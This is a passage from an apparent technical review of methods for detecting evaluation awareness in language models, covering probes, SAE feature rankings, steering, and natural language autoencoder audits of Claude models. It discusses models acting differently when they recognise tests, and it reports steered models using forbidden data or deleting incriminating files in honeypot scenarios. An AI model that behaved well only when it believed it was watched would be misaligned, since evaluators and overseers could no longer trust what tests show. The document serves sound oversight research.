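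Shrinkage keeps all the data and moves uncertain estimates towards a more plausible value. Suppose a feature fires in 0.5 percent of 10,000 tests and in none of 200 chats, while most other features in the dictionary fire at similar rates in both. We could add 400 imaginary chats in which the feature fires at its test rate, so it fires in two of them. The estimated chat rate becomes 2/600, or 0.33 percent, and tau falls from 1 to 0.33. If the feature fired in none of 10,000 chats, the same adjustment would give a tau of 0.96. Adding imaginary chats is better than adding one to every count because it moves each feature towards its own rate in the other context instead of the average rate of all features. The number of imaginary chats should be estimated from the data, as the sharing patterns are in mash.

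*Genetic effects on gene expression across human tissues*, a study of the GTEx data, used a joint analysis that controls the FDR across all tissues together. It found fewer affected genes overall than separate tests did, but more in the tissues with the fewest samples. The average number of tissues in which an affected gene was detected rose from 7.8 to 8.3, so effects looked slightly less specific. Shrinkage can also hide a truly specific feature if the smaller context has little data, but in that case there isn't enough data to establish that the feature is specific.

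Ten similar benchmarks can outweigh three kinds of real use even with equal sampling or shrinkage. Bondhus and colleagues address the same problem with tissues by building a tree from the similarity of their expression profiles and dividing the weight among tissues that are close together. Each brain region then counts for less, while distinctive tissues such as the testis keep more of their weight. When the number of brain regions grew from one to 13, weighting reduced the variance of the resulting changes in specificity scores by 73 percent for other tissues and 32 percent for brain regions.

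For language models, benchmarks that share a template would share their weight, as researchers want. But a realistic test might resemble real chats so closely that it shares its weight with them, and then the comparison between the two, which is the most informative, would count for less. Researchers could avoid this by calculating weights separately within tests and within real use.

Researchers can also arrange the contexts in a hierarchy, grouping individual benchmarks into kinds of test and those kinds into tests as a whole. Schug and colleagues used a hierarchy of tissues to find genes that are specific to the brain but active throughout it. They first selected genes whose entropy within a group of tissues was close to the maximum, then calculated Q, their score for specificity to a named tissue, for the whole group. Feature C from the comparison of scores would pass the first step,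 because its firing divides almost evenly between capability tests and safety tests (an entropy of 0.997 bits out of a possible 1). When tests and real use are each treated as a single context, its Q for tests is 0.43 bits, much closer to the ideal of zero than its 2.37 bits for capability tests alone. A detector for a single benchmark's template would fail the first step, because it would fire in only one kind of test.

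But grouping can hide narrower features. The pancreas contains several types of cell, and Schug and colleagues point out that a gene confined to a rare type can look weakly active everywhere when laboratories measure whole organs. A feature that fires only in tests where the model faces being shut down would likewise have a low average across all tests and would fail a requirement to fire evenly across them. Calculating scores at every level of the hierarchy would reveal such a feature, but each additional level adds comparisons that the significance tests must correct for.

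## Telling test-awareness from the look of test prompts

A feature can pass every check described so far and still be unrelated to test-awareness. Benchmark questions tend to follow a template, list lettered options and end with an instruction about how to answer, while messages from real users are more conversational. A feature that detects lettered options will therefore fire on many tests and few chats.

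Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how well wording alone distinguishes testing prompts from deployment prompts in a set that several studies use to score their probes. The set has 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), each labelled as testing or deployment. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that saw only word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "would" pointed to testing, while "write" and "message" pointed to deployment.

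In an earlier study of Llama 3.3 70B, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this kind of explanation. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on the SAD prompts, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation. But these baselines were too weak to support that conclusion, since word counts do far better than either. Their examples also suggest that the probe is sensitive to layout, because it classified maths questions from real users as tests.

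Nguyen and colleagues also steered the model with individual SAE features. They told it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, then tried to restore its accuracy. Features for answering multiple-choice questions, for deception and for test-awareness were among the most effective, but none recovered more than 25 percent of the lost accuracy. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22 percent, so these effects are weak evidence of what a feature represents.

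### What the open-model studies compared

Most studies of evaluation awareness use probes instead of ranking features one by one. These studies still matter for a feature search, because features come from the same activations and a search usually compares the same kinds of prompts.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. With a(x) for the activation on a prompt's last token, the probe's direction is the average difference:

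v = (1/16) Σ [a(user version) − a(evaluator version)]

A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto v. The researchers tested this direction on 100 chats from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. For calibration, they used more WildChat prompts and two other benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In all six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. At some other layers, the probe did worse than guessing. Random directions did not match the best results.

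The probe's scores were only weakly related to whether the models' responses showed awareness of being tested. A second language model graded 3,000 responses from each model to MASK prompts, and at least 93.9 percent showed no sign of awareness. Across individual prompts, the correlation between probe score and grade stayed below 0.19. In four of the six models, the highest correlation at any layer was lower than the highest for a random direction.

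Steering activations towards the evaluator side had a clearer effect. It raised the average grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. Results for a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, were irregular, and some settings produced empty responses.

The Olmo developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training, so the researchers could also look for the direction in the base models, before any training as an assistant. The base models already separated tests from chats, and their directions had cosine similarities of 0.72 and 0.83 with those from later stages. These results fit an early form of test-awareness, but they also fit sensitivity to format, since distinguishing exam questions from conversation helps a base model predict text.

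The paper acknowledges that WildChat and the benchmarks differ in topic, style and length, but argues that these differences are unlikely to dominate the probe because the 16 pairs used to build the direction differ only in the words that indicate a test or a real user. However, the AUROC comes from comparing WildChat prompts with benchmark prompts, which are not matched in this way. MASK prompts, for example, pressure a model to say something it believes to be false, which is unusual in ordinary chats. If the direction for "evaluator" overlaps with one for pressure or role-play, MASK prompts will score differently from ordinary chats whether or not the model recognises a test.

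Nayan and colleagues probed 35 models using the SAD prompts. The highest AUROC was 0.86, in a small Llama model. The best layer was at a median of 46 percent of the way through the network, but it was layer 1 of 31 in one Phi-4 model and the last layer in two Qwen2 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the best layer moved from late to early as models in two families got larger. But when Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26 percent of the network, and in one case 83 percent. These results are therefore a poor guide to which layer's features to search. Word counts also separate the SAD prompts almost perfectly, so probes at any depth could be detecting multiple-choice questions instead of test-awareness.

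*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (ICML 2026) used simulated work in which a model has a chance to misbehave. Most open models almost never mentioned being tested. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A feature for implausible tasks could therefore look test-specific, though it would also fire when a real user asked for something odd.

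The study also tried nine ways of building a steering direction for Kimi-K2.5, the open model that showed the most test-awareness. Four came from Anthropic's published audits of Claude. The only one of these that worked was a contrast between fiction and reality, but it changed harmful behaviour along with awareness. A new direction could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength, so awareness alone can't explain the drop in harm.

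### When two labels always coincide

Statistical adjustment can't separate test-awareness from prompt format if every test has one format and every chat has another. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with three kinds of reasoning, each represented by one benchmark. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but a probe for the source benchmark was just as accurate because the two labels were the same.

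Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation. But removing the benchmark's identity also removes the kind of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the probe had learned. The data therefore can't show whether the probe detected format or the kind of reasoning. Distinguishing them requires prompts in which the two vary independently, just as romanised text separated language from script.

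### Crossing format with purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, created prompts for Llama 3.1 8B whose format did not match their purpose. A language model rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark served as tests without benchmark formatting. She also matched the lengths of the ordinary benchmark questions and user requests, which had medians of 248 and 113 characters, respectively, before matching.

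She trained one probe the standard way, on benchmark questions versus ordinary requests, and another on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Four-group probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Rewritten user requests | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
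| MuTual openings | Test | Free-form | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | Real use | Free-form | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe separated prompts almost perfectly by format, regardless of their purpose. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark template, had almost no effect, so formality wasn't the cue. One problem was that the language model doing the rewriting sometimes filled in an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

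Devbunova concludes that the four-group probe learned the underlying concept, but its apparent success was on new prompts from the same sources as its training prompts. It could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogue, along with traces of the rewriting model, which had produced only the real-use prompts in benchmark format. When she applied the probe to two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, it classified none of their prompts as tests. The model being probed may not have recognised those prompts as tests either, but the result doesn't support the idea that the probe had found a general signal.

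Nayan and colleagues used the same four-way design to ask models directly whether a prompt came from a test. The best AUROC from any model was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts and 0.622 on the crossed prompts. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is roughly chance.

Their probes did somewhat better. In ten Gemma models, directions built from separate contrasting prompts scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on the crossed set, each at its best layer. This is more relevant evidence than the SAD results, but choosing the best of dozens of layers raises any score. Noël measured this effect by randomly swapping the labels within each training pair, which removes the direction's meaning, and then choosing the best layer as usual. For Qwen2.5-7B, these meaningless directions averaged an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt format, compared with a published 0.69 for the real direction. The models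 and prompts differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but some of the Gemma results may be no better than such a control.

Differences in topic are easier to rule out. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models trained to use Python type hints more often in tests. Probes trained without any coding examples still worked on coding tasks, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71, so topic can't account for the whole signal in those models. However, training the models to behave differently in tests may have made the signal unusually strong.

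### A two-by-two table for features

The same design works for ranking features. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tests are in benchmark format, compared with 50 of 1,000 chats. The invented features E and F fire at these rates:

| | Benchmark-format tests (900) | Benchmark-format chats (50) | Free-form tests (100) | Free-form chats (950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature E | 80% | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Feature F | 30% | 4% | 30% | 4% |

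If we ignore format, feature E fires in 722 tests and 59 chats, for a tau of 0.92, and feature F fires in 300 tests and 40 chats, for a tau of 0.87. A standard ranking would put E first, although E is equally likely to fire in a test and a chat of the same format.

Calculating a score separately within each format reveals this:

s = 1 − (firing rate in chats) / (firing rate in tests)

This equals tau when the feature fires more often in tests and is negative when it fires more often in chats. Feature E scores 0 in both formats, and F scores 0.87 in both. Ranking features by the lower of their two scores keeps a strong result in one format from hiding a failure in the other.

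The Gemma pilot provides real data for such a table, because Nayan and colleagues published the mean activations of three features that had looked more active in tests.

| | Feature 134 | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format tests | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 33.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Free-form tests | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Free-form user requests | 44.1 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
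| The same requests in a formal tone | 37.1 | 46.6 | 1.1 |

Feature 15800 responds to benchmark questions but hardly at all to user requests in the same format, so layout alone doesn't activate it. The tokens most closely associated with it include "Statements" and its Spanish equivalent, so it may detect a phrase that some benchmarks use. Among free-form prompts, it is more active in real requests than in tests, and its lower score is about −24.

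Feature 547 may be responding to formal tone rather than to being tested. Among free-form prompts, it averages 44.6 on tests and 13.8 on user requests, but rewriting the same requests in a formal tone raises their average to 46.6. Feature 134 is slightly more active on tests in both formats, with scores of 0.05 and 0.11, but a formal tone lowers its activation by 7.0, which is more than the difference between tests and requests in either format. None of the three is a convincing test-awareness feature.

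### Rewriting the prompts

Another approach is to change a prompt's wording and check whether the signal persists. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on the original SAD prompts and applied it to altered versions. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even as the model's own accuracy at identifying tests fell from 57.5 percent to as low as 33.8 percent. They concluded that the model's internal representation had persisted even though its answers had changed.

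However, the alterations were a poor test of whether the probe relied on format. One added instructions to answer in a structured format, and the other two added an opening that told the model it was being tested. All three kept the original question and its answer options, so a probe for multiple-choice questions would have been just as robust to them.

More extensive rewriting can change the task itself. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-play prompts to sound more like real requests. They generated seven versions of each prompt and kept the one that a probe rated most like deployment, or the original if none scored higher. The share of prompts above the probe's threshold for deployment rose from 14.8 to 26.4 percent, so most still looked like tests. Across six models, the rate of deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points.

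Xiong and colleagues attribute the change to evaluation awareness and say they checked that every rewrite kept the original prompt's intent. But in the example they print, the original prompt asks the model to answer a question while playing an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague. In the rewrite, someone asks for advice on how to damage the colleague's reputation. Acting out a lie and helping a real person tell one are different tasks, so a model may respond to them differently even if evaluation awareness plays no part.

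### How many wordings a comparison needs

Researchers also have to choose the words that announce a test. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed each pair around the same tasks. Directions built from the same pair but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

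The choice of words could even reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Noël calculates the reliability of a comparison between models as

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance between models, W is the variance in how models respond to different wordings, I is the variance in how they respond to different test items, and R is the remaining variance. k is the number of wordings, and n is the number of groups of items. With one wording, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unlimited items would have raised it only to 0.021. Reaching the conventional 0.80 would take about nine wordings if models differ as much as published results suggest. With the smaller differences that Noël measured, no number of wordings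 would be enough.

A feature search that uses such announcements therefore needs several wordings as well as several benchmarks.

### A better comparison

The weaknesses of these studies suggest a stricter design:

1. Collect benchmark questions and real user requests on the same topics, such as school maths.
2. Produce a benchmark-style and a conversational version of every prompt. The same language model should write all of them, so that traces of rewriting don't coincide with purpose. People should check that the task hasn't changed.
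3. Match the lengths of the four groups, and use equal numbers of documents in each.
4. Train a word-count classifier to tell tests from real requests within each format. If it does much better than chance, the groups still differ in wording.
5. Score features within each format, and rank them by the lower score.
6. Check the top candidates on whole benchmarks, and on collections of real requests, that played no part in the search.

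Devbunova matched lengths by dividing the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drawing the same number of user requests from each. Researchers could do the same within each topic. Equal numbers matter because the combination with the fewest prompts limits the search. In the invented example, only 50 chats were in benchmark format, so even a feature that never fired in them could have a true firing rate as high as about 6 percent.

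Even this design uses a prompt's source as its label, and a model may not treat every benchmark question as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. It added the sign for 99.7 percent of prompts from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, but for only 5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The rate for real chats from WildChat was 14.8 percent, so the model seemed to treat them as tests more often than it did the HarmBench requests.

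The sign is an imperfect measure of whether the model believes it is being tested. The training examples included benchmark prompts only if the model had used the sign, and chats only if it hadn't, which may have strengthened the model's reliance on format. But its use of the sign also depended on what it was told. The rate of use on HarmBench rose to 94.3 percent when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation, and the rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset in the comparison when the prompt said it was not one.

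Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether probes could predict the sign within a single dataset, where differences between benchmarks and chats can't help. A direction from the same earlier work as the 16 pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* did slightly worse than guessing on three of four datasets. It reached 0.93 on the fourth, a set of reasoning problems called BBH, but every prompt there began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Steering with this direction still raised the rate on HarmBench from 5 to about 41 percent. A direction can therefore change test-related behaviour without detecting which prompts the model takes for tests.

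### When a test leaves no trace

Whether a prompt is a test depends on who sent it and what they will do with the answer, not on its text. If a user pastes a benchmark question into a chat and the full input is the same as in the benchmark, the model's activations will be the same too, so no feature can distinguish the two cases. A feature can at most represent how much the input resembles a test, or whether the model classifies it as one.

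For the same reason, disguising tests well limits what a search can find. Suppose 95 percent of tests are drawn from exactly the same distribution as real chats, and the other 5 percent contain a giveaway, such as an obviously invented company. Any feature's firing rate can then differ between tests and real chats by at most 5 percentage points. A feature that detects the giveaway could still have a tau of 1, but it would fire on at most 5 percent of tests.

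If a model can't distinguish disguised tests from real use, a feature's silence on them isn't a failure, and the model's behaviour in them is good evidence of how it behaves in similar real conversations. It is hard to know, though, whether the disguise worked. Igor Ivanov, who designs such tests, reports that measures in the auditing tool Petri reduced how often models mentioned being tested, but when he showed models the transcripts and asked, they still recognised them as evaluations.

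*Deployment Awareness*, an essay on the limits of evaluation, points out that a misaligned model could pass tests without recognising them, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when it was confident that the situation was real. The relevant feature would then fire in some real conversations and never in tests, so a search restricted to test-specific features would miss it. Ranking features in both directions takes almost no extra work, but finding a rare sign of real use would require a very large sample of real conversations.

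## Evaluation-related features in audits of frontier models

Outside researchers can't examine the internals of closed models, so the evidence about test-related features in them comes mostly from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, which the company believed was the first for a frontier model. Anthropic had noticed that the model remarked on being tested increasingly often during training, and that models rarely behaved harmfully after such a remark. The model's good behaviour in tests might therefore depend partly on recognising them, perhaps even when it didn't mention them.

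### Ranking features by growth over training

Anthropic's search did not compare tests with real conversations. It compared two versions of the model on the same kinds of test:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.
2. Check that the autoencoder also works on other snapshots, with similar reconstruction error and sparsity.
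3. Average each feature's activation over the tokens of a dataset, once in an early snapshot and once in the final model.
4. Rank the features by how much their average increased.

Anthropic gives no formula, but this appears to be a difference of means between two versions of the model. When both versions read the same prompts, a feature can't rank highly merely because tests look different from chats. But a feature that grows more isn't necessarily more specific to tests. Suppose one feature's mean activation rises from 1 to 4 on both tests and chats, while another's stays at 3 on tests and 0 on chats. The first ranks higher, although only the second is specific to tests. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.5 could already recognise tests near the start of post-training, in which case the features it used to do so might have grown little.

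Four of the datasets tested for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or covering up wrongdoing. The table shows where six features ranked among the ten that grew most on each of these datasets.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
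| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Colons after JSON field names | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |

Anthropic chose the first four for further study. The last two each appeared on three of the four lists, more than the features for AI safety or fictional content did, so the choice depended on what the labels seemed to mean as well as on the ranking. This is reasonable, since a feature for colons is unlikely to represent test-awareness, but it means that people selected features that fitted the hypothesis from the candidates the ranking produced.

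The cleanest result comes from the honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Anthropic measured activations only on the honeypot prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the growth there. On the other three datasets it also measured them on the responses, so a feature for fakeness might have grown because the final model called more scenarios fake.

Anthropic doesn't report the size of the dictionary. One of the four features has the number 1,016,802, so if the numbering is consecutive, the search covered more than a million features. Anthropic also gives no p-values or error bars for the ranking. The main evidence against chance is that "fake or suspicious content" reached the top five on all four datasets, though the datasets are similar in style and so aren't four independent replications. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic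 had used in training, which may partly explain the growth on them. In the discussion *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, one speaker tentatively attributes Sonnet 4.5's awareness mostly to alignment fine-tuning.

For comparison, Anthropic ran the same ranking on pretraining documents, where features hardly changed, and on generic chat questions, where the largest changes were mostly in features for conversation formatting. A language model wrote the chat questions, so neither set shows what the features do in real use. The "fake or suspicious content" feature fires on false statements and invented terms, and it makes words such as "fraud" more likely. It presumably also fires when a real user asks about a phishing email. The evidence supports calling it a feature for fakeness that tests often activate, but not a feature specific to tests.

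Anthropic also used a second method, which didn't involve features. They subtracted an earlier model's score for each possible next token from the final model's score, then added the difference to the final model's score to exaggerate whatever training had changed. The exaggerated model mentioned being in a test more often, and often sooner. This supports the trend without relying on anyone's interpretation of a feature, but it doesn't identify the internal cause.

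### Suppressing the candidates in Sonnet 4.5

To see whether these features affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from them by subtracting a vector from its activations at every token. It tested 14 vectors: four for the chosen features, six for features found by less systematic methods, and four contrast vectors. For example, Anthropic found some of the six by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The six included features for fantasy and for living in a simulation.

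The contrast vectors are differences in activation between paired prompts, like the probe directions described earlier, but each came from a single pair. In the first pair, one prompt described a scenario as fictional and the other described it as real. In the second, the scenario was either hypothetical or current. The third pair contrasted an AI in a simulated test with an AI in a conversation with a user. In the fourth, one prompt put a statement about testing before a greeting and the other omitted the statement. Other wordings might have given quite different vectors, as they did in Noël's experiments.

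| Test | Responses that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | from 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often on the honeypots, but only some increased misaligned behaviour. As a control, Anthropic steered away from ten randomly chosen features, using vectors of the same length. The control vectors reduced mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.

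If steering with a given vector made no difference, each misaligned response would be equally likely to appear with or without steering, and the chance that all nine would appear with it is 1 in 512, or about 0.002. A Bonferroni correction for 14 vectors raises this to about 0.03. A vector that produced only five misaligned responses would not be significant after this correction. Each vector can also be compared with the random features, but because there are only ten of them, the p-value for a single vector cannot be lower than 1/11.

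The random baseline has two other weaknesses. First, Anthropic scaled the SAE features to a standard length but did not scale the contrast vectors, so the random features are a fair comparison only for the SAE features. Second, most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, so a random one may have little to do with the honeypots. Features that were active on the same prompts but had unrelated meanings, such as the one for JSON colons, would have been a harder test.

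Anthropic adjusted the steering strength to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent, so the highest rates are best read as showing what steering can do, not as estimates of how the model behaves in real use. It also tested some features on the same honeypots it had used to select them. A second experiment, in which another model played the user and the environment in 50 longer scenarios, comes closest to a test on held-out data. At least two vectors, the feature for fake or suspicious content and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random features.

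In one of these scenarios, the unsteered model refused to train on user data marked "do not use". When the feature for fake or suspicious content was suppressed, it used the data but acknowledged that this broke the rules. Most of the additional misbehaviour was this kind of compliance, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. No vector made the model behave worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and some vectors raised its misalignment rate on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's.

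These results fit Anthropic's conclusion that recognising tests explains only part of the model's good behaviour. They also fit the possibility that steering made the model less able to notice anything suspicious, which may make it easier to mislead whether or not it is in a test. Steering might also have weakened the model's reasoning. Anthropic mentions this as a possible cause in one honeypot, where the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should.

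Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites the Sonnet 4.5 work as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. The longer scenarios partly support this view. Two vectors stood out there, and one was a contrast vector built from two sentences. The other came from the sparse autoencoder, so the autoencoder was also of some use.

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if it had believed the scenarios were real, so the steered behaviour cannot be checked against a known answer. Hua and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model whose deployment behaviour was known. They trained the model to use Python type hints more in tests than in deployment, then steered it with a vector built from the model as it was before that training. The steered model behaved in tests as it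 did in deployment. This shows that the method can work, but a code-formatting habit deliberately tied to a test cue may be much easier to switch off than whatever affects a model's ethics.

### Do the features predict behaviour without steering?

Steering a feature can change behaviour that the feature doesn't normally affect. Anthropic therefore checked whether the four growth features predicted the model's unsteered behaviour. It sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts from the earlier snapshot. It didn't use the final model because too few of that model's responses were free of any mention of tests.

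The features were modestly better than chance at separating responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't. They predicted misaligned behaviour only weakly among responses that didn't mention a test. Both effects were weaker when Anthropic measured the features on the prompts alone. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation.

Counting 1,000 responses also overstates the evidence. Ten responses to one prompt share all of the prompt's activations, so an analysis of prompts has at most 100 independent observations. It can show that the model misbehaves more on some prompts than on others, but not why responses to the same prompt differ. Anthropic reports no random-feature baseline for these predictions, though in a dictionary of a million features, some unrelated ones would surely be weak predictors of behaviour on 100 prompts.

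### Translating activations into text

Later audits relied less on ranking features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that turns an activation into a paragraph of ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector h and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the average squared error:

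L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor. A sparse autoencoder has the same goal as an NLA but must describe an activation with a fixed list of features, while the NLA can use any words.

The two copies first learn from summaries of text that another Claude model wrote, which lets them explain about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for explanations that allow a better reconstruction, and this raises the figure to between 60 and 80 percent.

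The reward doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true, and the explanations often contain invented details. For example, one text was about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a specific Korean source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. However, they could check only claims about the text, and claims about what the model believes are harder to verify.

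To measure test-awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, researchers selected 50 random tokens from each response and had the NLA explain each one. A language model then judged whether any of the 50 explanations showed awareness of an evaluation, and one was enough for the whole transcript to count as aware. Two of the researchers also judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model 97 percent of the time.

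### SWE-bench problems and real conversations

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The rate was 16 percent in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested there. It was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

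The comparison uses the same model, verbaliser and judge on both sides. It also uses the same number of tokens, so a transcript isn't more likely to count as aware just because it is longer. But it doesn't control for the task. SWE-bench consists entirely of programming problems in a recognisable format, while people use Claude.ai for many purposes, so a difference between coding and conversation could account for part of the gap.

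Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had a closer control, 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Two of them, or 4 percent, counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Against this control, the SWE-bench rate is about six times as high, rather than more than 26 times. With only 50 transcripts, the true control rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. The top of that range is well below SWE-bench's 26 percent but close to the 16 percent in the destructive-coding test. The researchers treated roughly 5 percent as the noise floor, and 10 of their 16 evaluations exceeded it. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test.

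The any-of-50 rule makes these rates sensitive to small errors. If the judge had a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each explanation, independently of the others, it would flag about 40 percent of transcripts. The low rate on Claude.ai shows that errors were much rarer than that in ordinary conversations, but they could be more common on software problems, where explanations often discuss tests of code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the main difficulty was distinguishing recognition of a benchmark from a description of the task.

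Some SWE-bench explanations mention the benchmark by name. This suggests that the model recognised the source of the problem, which isn't quite the same as believing that someone was testing it. Alternatively, because the verbaliser began as a copy of Opus 4.6, it might have recognised a trace of a familiar bug in the activation and added the name itself. The researchers think this is less likely than if they had asked the model a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives only one activation at a time and never the whole text.

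They also steered Opus 4.6 along a direction for testing in six evaluations. Steering towards it raised the measured awareness in all six, and steering away lowered it. This shows that the NLA can detect the direction when someone adds it, but not that the unsteered model believed it was in a test. They then had a language model rewrite prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, although several of the differences were within the noise. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory, so it removed the exam format as well as the unrealistic setting.

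The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model's own words revealed. The researchers suggest that 50 tokens were too small a sample for a response of several thousand. If signs of awareness appeared on 50 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them 53 percent of the time. But a larger sample might not solve the problem, because even explanations of tokens next to an explicit mention often contained no sign of awareness. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

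### Unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group of partners in April, used the same kind of verbaliser. Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation from its automated behavioural audits, then applied the verbaliser at the start of the model's turns. Of these turns, 83.0 percent showed no awareness of being evaluated, 9.4 percent were ambiguous and 7.6 percent showed awareness, which the response usually did not mention.

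The same data give much higher rates when counted by conversation or investigation instead of by turn. About 29 percent of conversations contained some unspoken awareness, as did a majority of full investigations, each of which can include many conversations. Anthropic notes that some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation more openly, which may have contributed to the higher rates. A longer record also has more chances to include at least one positive turn, so the rate per turn is the fairest to compare with other settings.

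For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 Claude Code transcripts from internal use, with about 2,700 turns. Seven turns, or about 0.3 percent, showed signs of evaluation awareness, and the model mentioned a test in none of them. The rate in audits was almost 30 times as high. However, the audits involved far more dramatic situations than everyday programming, including threats of shutdown and the discovery of wrongdoing. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness might be more common in real situations with high stakes. To distinguish evaluation awareness from a reaction to high stakes, Anthropic would need real conversations about similarly serious matters.

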